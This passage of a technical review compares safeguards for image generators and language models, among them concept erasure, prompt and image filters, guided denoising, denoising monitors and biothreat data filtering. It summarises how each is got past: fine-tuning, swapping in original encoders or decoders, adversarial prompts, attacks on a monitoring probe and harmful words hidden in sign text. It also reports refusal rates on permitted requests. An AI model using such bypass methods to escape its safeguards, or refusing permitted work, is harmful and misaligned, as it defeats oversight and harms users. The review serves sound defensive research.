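| Liu and Zhang, after DreamBooth | 76.5% | 47.0% | 81.0% | 58.3% |
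| Liu and Zhang, after reversed ESD | 100.0% | 76.7% | 99.3% | 48.8% |

The unedited model averaged 77.9% over the ten objects in the audit and 74.9% in Liu and Zhang's study, so reversed ESD completely undid ordinary ESD. Results for UCE were less even, and fine-tuning sometimes made the model worse at drawing the object. Golf balls were still recognisable in 68.5% of pictures after UCE, but DreamBooth then reduced that to 15.0%.

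Liu and Zhang argue that the erased objects were dormant in the weights. Their experiment doesn't show whether this is true, because DreamBooth can teach a model subjects it has never seen, and they report no comparison with a model trained without these objects. They also don't make clear whether the original model or the erased one supplied the training target in reversed ESD. But the distinction between dormant and relearned objects hardly matters to a developer about to publish the weights, because either way the model could generate a French horn again within minutes.

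### Text encoder or denoiser

ESD and UCE both edit the denoiser, but a developer could edit the text encoder instead. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, compared the two options by erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, AdvUnlearn, alternates between searching for a change to the prompt that brings the concept back and applying ESD's training target to that altered prompt. A second term in the loss penalises any change in the model's predictions for 243 harmless prompts. They tested the finished models with a different attack, which uses the erased model itself to search for altered prompts. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures; a lower FID is better.

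| Method | Part edited | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | None | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoiser | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Applying ESD to the text encoder blocked nearly every attack but badly damaged ordinary pictures, with an FID of 59.10. Every prompt passes through the encoder, and ESD's loss has no term to protect prompts unrelated to the erased concept. This damage probably explains part of the low attack success rate, because a model that produces worse pictures of everything will also produce less recognisable nudity.

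The two AdvUnlearn rows make a fairer comparison, since their FIDs are almost the same. Editing the encoder instead of the denoiser cut attack success from 64.79% to 21.13%. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the term for harmless prompts, attack success on the denoiser fell to 43.48%, but image quality worsened, with FID rising to 26.48.

The encoder edit has drawbacks that FID doesn't measure. The score for how well pictures match their prompts fell from 0.311 to 0.290, compared with 0.302 for ESD on the denoiser. Training is also slow, at 78.57 seconds per iteration, so the 1,000 iterations take about 22 hours on one professional graphics card. A faster version takes 12.13 seconds per iteration but lets 28.87% of attacks through.

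AdvUnlearn's advantage over older methods was larger for styles and objects. After each method erased Van Gogh's style, attacks succeeded 2% of the time against AdvUnlearn's encoder, 36% against ESD and 96% against UCE. For churches, the rates were 6% against AdvUnlearn and 60% against ESD. Training only the encoder's first layer was enough in these cases, but for nudity, resistance to attacks kept improving as Zhang and colleagues trained more layers.

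### Why an edited encoder protects only while in use

AdvUnlearn's encoder edit leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged, so the denoiser can still draw nudity when given suitable vectors. Someone who has downloaded the model can put the original encoder back. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, but it would recreate Stable Diffusion 1.4. SafeCLIP, the safety-trained encoder that Friedrich and colleagues tried, has the same weakness.

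Zhang and colleagues did move their edited encoder into three other generators.

| Generator | Attack success with its own encoder | With the edited encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% |

A developer can conveniently train one encoder and reuse it. But the protection is present only when that encoder is in use, and it weakens when the denoiser differs from the one used in training.

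Attackers can also get around the encoder edit while it is in place. Attacks using vectors learned from pictures, as in the 2023 audit, succeeded 39.44% of the time for nudity and 48% for parachutes, compared with 14% for parachutes when attackers altered text prompts instead. Zhang and colleagues note that this technique can make a model represent objects that were not in its training data, so these figures may overstate how much of the concept was left, although the attacks still bypassed the edit.

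### Defining a concept by more than its name

If erasure fails because it targets a name, a fuller description of the concept might help. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) still described the concept in text, but put it in varied contexts. They taught the model to treat "Barack Obama" as "a man", and also used prompts in which Obama is waving or shaking hands. This resisted three published recovery attacks better than the same erasure methods did with a single keyword. But when they tried it on edits to cross-attention, the model also started to forget waving and smiling, so they had to blend the context into only the name's vectors.

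*Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes TICoE, a method that uses pictures as well as text to erase a concept. To erase "church", TICoE first has a language model write many variants, such as "gothic church" and "church tower". Each training step uses a random weighted average of the variants' vectors, so the training covers the space between the phrases as well as the phrases themselves. TICoE also uses 200 pictures of churches made by the unedited generator, which it processes at several scales to separate the church from its surroundings. The training target is the same as ESD's.

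Li and colleagues tested TICoE on nudity, Van Gogh's style and three objects, using ordinary prompts and two attacks that search for adversarial prompts. For guns, the attacks succeeded 2% and 4% of the time against TICoE, compared with 20% and 47% against ESD. The rates were 10% and 15% against Co-Erasing, a 2025 method that also uses pictures, but Co-Erasing made the model worse at drawing similar-looking objects. After it erased guns, the model drew a recognisable camera only 39.7% of the time, compared with 92.1% after TICoE and 92.5% for the unedited model.

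The phrases seem to contribute more to this result than the pictures. The first attack's success rate rose from 2% to 38% when Li and colleagues stopped averaging phrases, and to 16% when they stopped processing pictures at several scales. The 2% may be somewhat lucky. Versions with 20 and 40 phrases had rates of 12% and 20%, and the scores move in steps of two points, which would fit a test of only about 50 prompts. Li and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether a better definition of the concept also makes the erasure harder to undo.

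### A decoder that blanks unsafe pictures

*PATRONUS* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to defend against attackers who have the weights and can fine-tune them. It trains the decoder, the last part of the generator, to restore harmless images as usual but return a blank when the compressed image is pornographic. This works like an output filter, except that an attacker can't remove it by deleting a line of code. *PATRONUS* also trains the denoiser to stop producing pornographic images.

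They then hardened both parts against fine-tuning. In each training round, they simulated an attacker by fine-tuning a temporary copy on unsafe data with randomly chosen settings. They checked whether the copy could produce unsafe images again, then adjusted the real weights so that this fine-tuning would have failed. A separate loss on harmless images preserved normal use.

Patronus resisted attacks that used only prompts well. Li and colleagues tried each prompt five times and counted the attack as successful if human reviewers judged any of the pictures unsafe. On three sets of adversarial prompts, the attack success rates were 3%, 3% and 1% for Patronus, compared with 9%, 5% and 28% for ESD and 32%, 15% and 21% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which had filtered training data.

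For the fine-tuning test, the researchers trained the denoisers on 200 captioned pornographic images and measured how closely the output matched unsafe prompts. A black picture scores between 15 and 16. ESD's score reached 32.5 after one iteration, while Patronus's stayed near 17.5 for all 500 iterations. Patronus began to fail when the attacker used more than 2,000 images and 500 iterations. The researchers estimate that an attacker needs 10 times as much data and 25 times as much computation as for earlier defences, which is a real improvement but still within reach of a determined person.

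An attacker could also replace the decoder, as with the text encoder. Li and colleagues tested this by restoring the original decoder and fine-tuning only the hardened denoiser, on 3,000 images. The training error stayed above the original model's, although it came close with two of the five optimisers. Training error is only an indirect sign of what the pictures would look like. If the original denoiser is also public, as it is for Stable Diffusion 1.4, nobody needs to attack the hardened one. A defence like Patronus is therefore useful mainly for models whose unprotected weights have never been released.

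TICoE uses images in training, and the audit learned its vectors from images, but in both cases the finished model still received its request through the text prompt. None of the studies tested for the form of cross-modal leakage in which an erased concept returns when a user gives the generator an image as input.

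## Prompt filters, guided denoising and image checkers in image generators

The code that Stable Diffusion's developers published in August 2022 also included a safeguard outside the generator. A checker examined each finished picture and replaced any that looked unsafe with a black image.

The checker uses CLIP to turn the picture into a vector *v*, and compares the direction of that vector with 17 stored concept vectors *c<sub>i</sub>*. It blocks the picture if, for any concept,

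(*v* · *c<sub>i</sub>*) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*c<sub>i</sub>*‖) > τ<sub>i</sub>

where τ<sub>i</sub> is that concept's threshold. Three more vectors represent children. If the picture matches one of those, the checker lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01.

Stable Diffusion's developers published the concept vectors its image checker uses, but not the words behind them. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) recovered the words by running a large vocabulary through CLIP and looking for matches with the published vectors. The concepts all concerned sexual content, so the checker did not screen for violence or gore. Anyone running the open code could also switch the checker off, because it runs as a separate step after the image is generated.

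### Filters that read the prompt

A filter that checks the prompt can refuse a request before the generator runs. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these filters on prompts for nudity and violence, many of them adversarial. Each filter was set to stop 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, an ordinary text classifier caught 25% of the unsafe prompts. Latent Guard, which looks for harmful concepts in the text encoder's vectors, caught 40%, as did GuardT2I, which uses a language model to translate those vectors back into words. On harmless prompts that closely resembled unsafe ones, the text classifier wrongly stopped 38%, Latent Guard 16% and GuardT2I 33%.

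Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGuider*, report much better results. Stable Diffusion's text encoder adds an end marker to every prompt, and they found that the marker's vector gathers information from all the words before it. A small neural network classifies the prompt from this vector alone. If the prompt looks unsafe, SafeGuider searches for changes that make the vector look safe while keeping as much of the meaning as possible, and the user gets a harmless picture instead of a refusal. At most 5.48% of attacks succeeded, even for types of attack absent from the training data. Commercial filters let through 2.06% to 99.16% of attacks, depending on the type. Li, Wu and colleagues didn't include SafeGuider in their comparison, so it's unclear how it would do on their prompts.

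Friedrich and colleagues found that the same prompt can give a safe picture on one try and an unsafe one on the next, so even a very good prompt filter can't predict which picture the generator will produce.

### Steering away from unsafe pictures

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) acts during denoising. At each step, an ordinary generator predicts the noise twice, once with the user's prompt *c* and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

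ε<sub>guided</sub> = ε(*x<sub>t</sub>*) + *s*[ε(*x<sub>t</sub>*, *c*) − ε(*x<sub>t</sub>*)]

This is classifier-free guidance, and *s* is typically about 7.5. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) makes a third prediction, using a fixed text *u* that lists unwanted things such as violence and nudity. It then subtracts a safety term inside the brackets:

ε<sub>safe</sub> = ε(*x<sub>t</sub>*) + *s*[ε(*x<sub>t</sub>*, *c*) − ε(*x<sub>t</sub>*) − μ(ε(*x<sub>t</sub>*, *u*) − ε(*x<sub>t</sub>*))]

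Suppose the predictions at one point in the unfinished image are 0.3 without a prompt, 0.5 with the user's prompt and 0.6 with the unsafe text. Ordinary guidance gives 0.3 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.8. If μ is 0.5, the safety term is 0.15 and the result drops to 0.3 + 7.5 × 0.05 = 0.675. At the next step, the model makes all three predictions again from the altered image.

SLD calculates μ separately for each point, and μ is zero where the prediction for the user's prompt already exceeds the one for the unsafe text by a set margin. The full method also carries over part of the correction from earlier steps. Its milder settings delay the correction for several steps so that the picture's composition can settle.

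The safety term resembles the subtraction that ESD trains into the weights. SLD does not change the weights, so an operator can change the list of unwanted things or remove the term at any time. SLD also requires a third run of the denoiser at every step.

*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) tested SLD's strongest setting on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The setting cut the share of unsafe images from 41% to 23% on prompts that tend to produce them, and from 49% to 20% on adversarial versions of those prompts. It also worsened image quality, raising FID from 14.43 to 18.79.

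### Watching the picture form

SLD applies the same procedure to every request, including harmless ones. Several 2026 methods instead monitor the denoising and intervene only when they detect signs of a problem.

Li, Wu and colleagues' own method can stop generation early. Classifier-free guidance already runs the denoiser with and without the prompt, so they take the difference between the two runs' activations. They summarise each channel of that difference by its mean and its typical magnitude after 5, 10 and 15 of the 50 steps. A linear classifier then decides once, after step 15, whether to stop. They trained it on 144 examples of the unwanted concept and 256 harmless ones, with no attack prompts.

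At a 5% false-alarm rate, this method caught between 92.4% and 95.8% of unsafe prompts on five generators, 4 to 16 percentage points more than the best competing method on each. On harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones, it wrongly stopped 5.3% with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% with Stable Diffusion 3.5, after some adjustment on 200 such prompts. Stopping early saved 61% to 72% of the generation time. But the attack prompts came from existing collections, so the results don't show how well the detector would do against someone trying to fool it.

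A 5% false-alarm rate is also high for a public service. If 1% of 10,000 requests were unsafe, the detector would stop about 95 of the 100 unsafe ones and 495 harmless ones, so about five in six of the stopped requests would be harmless.

*GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) is designed to repair unsafe pictures instead of blocking them. Near the end of denoising, when shapes are recognisable, a classifier checks a preview for nudity and violence and marks the unsafe region. A second image model proposes five replacements for that region. GuardPaint inserts the best one if the classifier scores it as safer than the original and it passes checks for matching the prompt and blending in. If no replacement passes, the original picture goes through unchanged, whereas Stable Diffusion's old checker would have blacked it out.

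The classifier correctly labelled 97% of safe test images, 89% of violent ones and 78% of nude ones. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, GuardPaint cut the success rate of one attack from 7.00% to 1.79% and of another from 8.25% to 1.94%. It helped less on FLUX.1-dev, where one attack's success rate fell only from 8.25% to 6.99%. Dhoot and colleagues took the undefended rates from an existing benchmark instead of measuring them again, so I wouldn't read much into a difference that small.

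GuardPaint is slow when it makes a repair. Each check that triggers a repair adds 7 to 8 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and about 20 seconds on FLUX.1-dev, and the recommended setting is two checks. Li, Wu and colleagues generated an entire picture with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2.4 seconds, although on a different graphics card. Harmless pictures usually need only a quick pass through the classifier.

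Han and Lee keep SLD's basic idea but use a small neural network to set the strength of the correction. Every five steps, a probe estimates from the unfinished image how unsafe the final picture will be. The network then outputs a strength between 0 and 1, and the system subtracts the unsafe direction only where the user's prompt also steers the image in that direction. They trained the network by reinforcement learning, with rewards for lowering the unsafe score and for attractive pictures that matched the prompt, and penalties for strong interventions.

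On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this left 21% of images from ordinary unsafe prompts unsafe, and 17% of those from adversarial prompts. That is only two or three points better than SLD, but image quality suffered less, with an FID of 15.76. A detector not used in training gave similar rates. Han and Lee don't report how often the network alters harmless requests.

Correcting every five steps took 2.05 seconds per picture and gave an unsafe share of 21% on ordinary prompts. Correcting at every step lowered that share to 17% but took 4.35 seconds per picture. Correcting every six steps gave an unsafe share of 34%.

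### Unsafe content that enters midway

In the same October 2026 paper, Han and Lee tested what happens when unsafe content enters after denoising has begun from a harmless prompt. The table shows the percentage of Stable Diffusion 1.5 images that were unsafe on 200 sexual prompts.

| Defence | Unsafe from the start | Enters early | Enters midway | Enters late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 60% | 72% | 65% |
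| PurifyGen, which cleans the prompt's vectors | 22% | 64% | 69% | 62% |
| UCE, which edits the weights | 23% | 52% | 58% | 54% |
| SLD, strongest setting | 22% | 51% | 58% | 61% |
| Han and Lee's method | 19% | 28% | 33% | 48% |

PurifyGen was hardly better than no defence once the unsafe content entered after the start. SLD still helped somewhat with early entry, but with late entry it lowered the rate only from 65% to 61%. Han and Lee's method did much better in the first half of denoising, but it also struggled with late entry because few steps remained in which to correct the picture. (The paper elsewhere gives 68% instead of 60% for early entry with no defence.)

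SLD recalculates its correction at every step, so Han and Lee don't seem quite right to argue that it fails because it corrects the image once and can't respond to later changes. Its fixed settings may instead be too weak to correct an image that changes suddenly.

This kind of attack requires control over the denoising process, which a user who can only send prompts to a hosted service normally lacks. Someone running the weights has that control, but could also remove SLD or the network that adjusts the correction. The comparison also leaves out checkers that examine the finished picture, which could detect unsafe content at whatever stage it entered.

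Han and Lee tested attacks aimed at their own monitoring. When an attack accounted for both the probe and the corrections, the probe missed 17% of unsafe images, up from 4%, and 35% of the final pictures were unsafe.

### Words on a sign that change the scene

Newer generators can also draw legible writing. A user might ask for a bus station with a large sign and specify the sign's words in the same prompt, and the generator may treat those words as part of the scene description. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene*, call this rendered-text semantic leakage. In one of their examples, the sign was supposed to read "A brown leather suitcase by the door", and a suitcase appeared in the scene.

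They measured the effect with 60 harmless targets, such as a dog or a red jacket, that were named only in the text the image was supposed to display. They generated six images per target, covered the text, and had a vision-language model judge whether the target appeared in the rest of the image.

| Generator | Targets that leaked at least once in six tries |
|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 98.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 98.3% |
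| FLUX.2-dev | 95.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 91.7% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 78.3% |
| LongCat | 71.7% |

When Li, Wang and colleagues kept the scene but changed the words on the sign, the judge no longer found the targets. Bad spelling isn't the main cause either, since the key words were spelled correctly about 92% of the time in the clearest cases of leakage from the two commercial generators, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2.

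This becomes cross-modal leakage when the words are harmful, because content meant to appear only as writing appears as a scene. Many image services have a language model rewrite the user's prompt, partly to remove unsafe requests, but the rewriter has to preserve words the user wants displayed. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4 as the rewriter. Two text classifiers together flagged all the directly harmful prompts before rewriting and 42.7% afterwards. For prompts with harmful content only in the display text, the share flagged fell less, from 98.3% to 87.5%. After rewriting, the display-text prompts produced unsafe images 52.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the directly harmful ones.

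So rewriting largely misses the problem, but a text filter that reads the whole prompt, including the quoted words, can catch nearly all of it. I expect a filter that ignored quoted words would also miss it. The gap between rewriting and filtering may be smaller for a rewriter that is trying to make prompts safe, because the instructions to GPT-5.4 asked it to preserve the content and didn't mention safety. An automated search had also refined the display-text prompts.

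Li, Wang and colleagues found that FLUX.2-dev forms the scene before the letters become legible, so they suppressed parts of the display text's representation during the first 20 denoising steps and restored them afterwards. This reduced leakage on the harmful prompts from 97.5% to 65.0%, but it also lowered the share of words rendered correctly on prompts with several pieces of text, from 93.7% to 86.7%.

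### Layers in a hosted service

A company that hosts its own generator can combine these safeguards and measure the drawbacks of adding each one. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) covers 4o image generation, which is built into a chat model. OpenAI turned thousands of adversarial conversations from outside testers into an automated safety evaluation.

| Safeguards in use | No policy-violating output | Permitted requests not refused |
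|---|---|---|
| Prompt blocking and output blocking | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| The same, plus refusals by the chat model | 97.1% | 85.6% |

Adding the chat model's refusals cut the failure rate from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised the share of permitted requests that the system refused from 5.9% to 14.4%. The requests came from adversarial testing, so ordinary users probably met fewer wrongful refusals. The figures don't separate prompt blocking from output blocking, and they describe an older system. OpenAI has since added safeguards for risks that come with more capable generators, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*.

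## A language model trained without biothreat text

Developers can't protect an open-weight language model with the blockers and monitors of a hosted service. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, had consistently undone the safeguards developers add to weights after pretraining. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, applied the safeguard to the training data instead. They trained language models from scratch with and without text relevant to biological weapons, then tried to teach the filtered models the missing information.

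Few public studies train a model this way, partly because of the expense. A $476,000 computing contract covered the team's pretraining runs. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who had the idea for the study, said that AI companies could easily do such work but are "incredibly secretive". OpenAI had disclosed that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for its 2025 open-weight model. But according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the paper, no company had described its filtering method or measured precisely how filtering affected a model's capabilities.

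### Removing the documents

The filter first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. To make the list, the team had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract terms from papers that experts had marked as relevant to biothreats, then dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. The list is broad and includes "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly" as well as the names of viruses.

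A small classifier can then review the flagged documents. It estimates the probability that each chunk of a document contains biothreat-related knowledge. If any chunk scores above 0.0105, or about 1%, the document is removed.

The team trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called annealing, on 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more academic papers and examples of instructions. The "strong filter" used only the term list and removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "weak filter" was the same for web text but added the classifier for annealing, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. The team replaced the removed documents with ones that the list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the model still saw a similar amount of science.

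Most of what the term list removed was probably harmless. Llama labelled only about 11% of a set of roughly 75,000 flagged web documents as relevant. A much looser filter, which removed a document only if the classifier scored it above 0.5, took out 0.94% of the web text. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much to miss as little as possible, and in their tests the list caught 98% of relevant documents. That figure comes mainly from scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The list had already flagged every web page in the test, so the test couldn't reveal relevant web pages that the list had missed.

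Filtering cost little compared with training. The team estimated the computation for one training run from the number of parameters and tokens:

8.32 × (6.86 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (5.5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 3.14 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations

Building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter took 2.62 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, or 0.83% as many as training the model. Preparing examples for the classifier took about two thirds of the filter's operations. Checking documents against the term list requires only text searches on ordinary processors, and it removes the need to run the classifier on more than 90% of them.

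### A test that models can pass by guessing

To measure what the models had learned, the team used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions written by experts on subjects such as virology, viral vectors and the history of bioweapons. The benchmark is a proxy because it tests background knowledge that could be useful to someone making a weapon but is fairly harmless in itself. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model could help make a weapon, which may also require planning, using tools or interpreting images.

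The questions have four options, so random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three larger language models scored between 50% and 55% when given the options without the questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly, leaving 868. Their unfiltered model had scored 73% on the removed questions and 43% on the rest.

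They also used a cloze format, in which the model never sees the options together. The researchers calculate how probable the model finds each answer *a* after the question *q*, and correct for the answer's length *n*:

score(*a*) = (1/*n*) log P(*a* | *q*)

The answer with the highest score, after correcting for length, counts as the model's choice. Without this correction, long answers would usually score lower because each extra word makes the whole answer less probable. This format worked for 1,076 questions. The others require the options to be shown together, for example because one option is "Both A and C".

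| Model | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

EleutherAI's description of the best filtered models as close to random chance is true only of their cloze scores. In the multiple-choice format, the weak filter removed half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, and the strong filter removed about 42%. With 868 questions, that difference is within sampling error.

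Two more filtered models, trained on web text that was also screened with the classifier, had similar scores, so the drop is unlikely to have come from one unlucky training run. The team also checked whether the filtered models were just unfamiliar with multiple-choice tests. Extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, with biothreat material removed, raised the scores of the unfiltered and weakly filtered models by about two points each, and the gap remained.

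The models are small, at 6.9 billion parameters, and were never meant to compete with others of their size. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test. That model didn't know much about the subject, so filtering could make only a limited difference. The filter also had an advantage because its term list came from the same collection of papers as many of the test questions. It might do worse on dangerous knowledge that is less thoroughly catalogued.

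### Prompts, activations and harmless fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its representations of chosen material. They also tried a version of circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, in which the model learns to behave safely while an attacker disturbs its activations.

Neither approach was clearly better against attacks that change only the prompt. Circuit breaking held up better when the prompt contained 16 sample questions with answers, while filtering did better on average against prompts optimised by an automated search. In both cases the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one.

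O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the activations directly, which requires the weights. The filtered models resisted these attacks well in the cloze format. In the multiple-choice format the attacks were surprisingly effective, and circuit breaking with latent adversarial training resisted them better. The team suspects that the attack taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. This fits the cloze result, though they didn't test the explanation separately.

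The methods differed more clearly after benign fine-tuning. After training on Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working.

Friedrich and colleagues' image generator, by contrast, became less safe after benign fine-tuning, perhaps because drawing better is enough to make a violent scene recognisable. Learning to write better in general doesn't give a language model the facts it lacks about a virus.

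### Fine-tuning on biothreat papers

The team adversarially fine-tuned the models on the experts' collection of 24,453 biothreat-related papers, which includes sources for the test questions. Each model went through the collection twice, for about 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 training steps. None of ten earlier studies the team reviewed had used more than 3,000 steps. The team attacked each model four times, twice by updating all the weights and twice with LoRA.

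Every model improved with fine-tuning. The circuit-broken model soon returned to the unfiltered model's level, but EleutherAI reports that the filtered models were still "noticeably worse" at the end. On that basis, O'Brien and colleagues claim that filtering provides more than ten times the tamper resistance of the methods applied after pretraining.

EleutherAI counts filtering as tamper-resistant if the filtered model still scores below the unfiltered one after the attack. This standard is lenient because a model could regain most of the missing knowledge and still meet it. EleutherAI also distinguishes resistance from robustness and doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data.

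In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the unfiltered and strongly filtered models with a different, much shorter attack of 293 steps. On questions held out from the attack, the filtered model scored 45.3% and the unfiltered one scored 60.0%, so filtering again seemed to help.

They then showed that this gap depends partly on how the developer happens to store the model. Different sets of weights can compute exactly the same outputs but respond differently to fine-tuning. An attacker can convert one set into another with little compute and no data.

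| Model in the retest | Accuracy on attack questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, weights that learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, weights that learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The results don't fully support Rosati and colleagues' conclusion that the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is an artifact of the form of the weights. The converted filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the questions used in the attack but remained six points behind on the held-out ones, although that difference is uncertain with only three runs per model. A fairer comparison would also convert the unfiltered model to the faster form, since an attacker would choose the best form for either. Results from 293 steps also don't establish what happens after 10,000. Still, the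 retest undermines any guarantee that a filtered model will resist the attack for a particular number of steps.

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that the number of steps matters much. Anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more for little extra money, and their own attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics cards. They expect good data to be harder to get. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and assembling dangerous material might take rarer expertise. But that total includes writing test questions, and the biology papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research.

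In the 2026 version of the paper, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues added a test of how the quality of the attacker's data matters. They fine-tuned models on the 80,000 removed documents that the classifier had scored highest. This restored less knowledge than the same number of tokens from the experts' papers, especially in the cloze format. So an attacker who runs a similar filter over the web may do worse than one with a curated collection. The team expects the difference to shrink if the attacker has everything the filter removed.

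### When the missing text is in the prompt

A model trained without biothreat text can still use such text when it appears in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biothreat-related papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were supposed to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered model scored close to chance without the abstracts and close to the unfiltered model with them.

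This is the main gap in the safeguard, because many systems now search the web and put what they find into the prompt. The test was easier than a real search, since each prompt contained the right abstract and nothing misleading. It also required little more than finding an answer in a short passage. A model that can do that may still be unable to combine several papers into a workable plan, particularly if it has never learned the background.

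Circuit breaking covers this gap because it acts on how the model processes the topic, wherever the facts come from. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt included the abstract. Compared with models that had filtering alone, they also better resisted sample questions in the prompt and attacks on activations, and did about as well on the other tests.

No combination of filtering and circuit breaking resisted an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstracts. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model to remove the circuit breaking, then use the prompt to supply the facts that filtering kept out.

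### False facts

Besides filtering out biothreat text, the team tried to teach the models false biology. Claude rewrote the experts' papers in two versions, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one with drastic changes and constant references to school-level cell biology. The team mixed these documents into the annealing data for filtered models.

Training the models on false documents didn't work. The models seemed slightly slower to learn from adversarial fine-tuning in the multiple-choice format, but the documents often raised their scores on the other tests. The false statements can't have taught the models the correct facts, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced errors that didn't form a consistent false account.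 Anthropic had earlier changed models' beliefs with synthetic documents, so the failure may be due more to these particular documents than to the idea.

### Facts and willingness

Filtering seems to work less well when the target is a kind of behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from another group, one of which had been trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. Fine-tuning the filtered model to comply with harmful requests was only slightly harder than fine-tuning the unfiltered one, and getting it to comply by putting examples in the prompt was considerably easier.

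Their explanation is that a precise scientific fact appears in few documents, so a developer can remove nearly all of them. A model can be rude or attempt a harmful request without knowing any rare facts, and it can learn these tendencies from many kinds of text. Friedrich and colleagues saw something similar in images, where filtering reduced nudity but hardly affected hate. The language-model comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets of models also differ in size, training and filter.

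### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published a filtering experiment of its own the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. They compared six ways to recognise harmful documents, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful (precision) with the share of harmful documents flagged (recall):

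F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions scored highest, at 0.96, but was too expensive to run on the whole training set. Chen and colleagues instead used a much smaller fine-tuned model, which scored 0.94. They also had Claude check the documents that the small model flagged, but this two-step filter slightly raised the trained model's score on dangerous knowledge. Chen and colleagues think the real training data may have differed too much from the documents used to compare the classifiers, which language models had written.

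With the small classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction, because they measure it from the 25% that guessing would give:

1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

They found no significant loss in general knowledge, ordinary science, code or prose at this setting. By the same calculation, the *Deep Ignorance* filters cut the advantage over guessing on the full WMDP-Bio test by 42% to 46%. The studies used different models and covered different weapons, so the gap doesn't show which filter was better. Chen and colleagues also kept the questions that models can guess from the answer options. Both their scores are below the 46% that the longest-answer rule gets on the biology questions, which suggests their models weren't using that shortcut very well.

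The Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues therefore supports the finding that filtering can remove some dangerous knowledge without obvious damage to a model's other capabilities. It doesn't test the claim about tamper resistance, because they left fine-tuning to future work.

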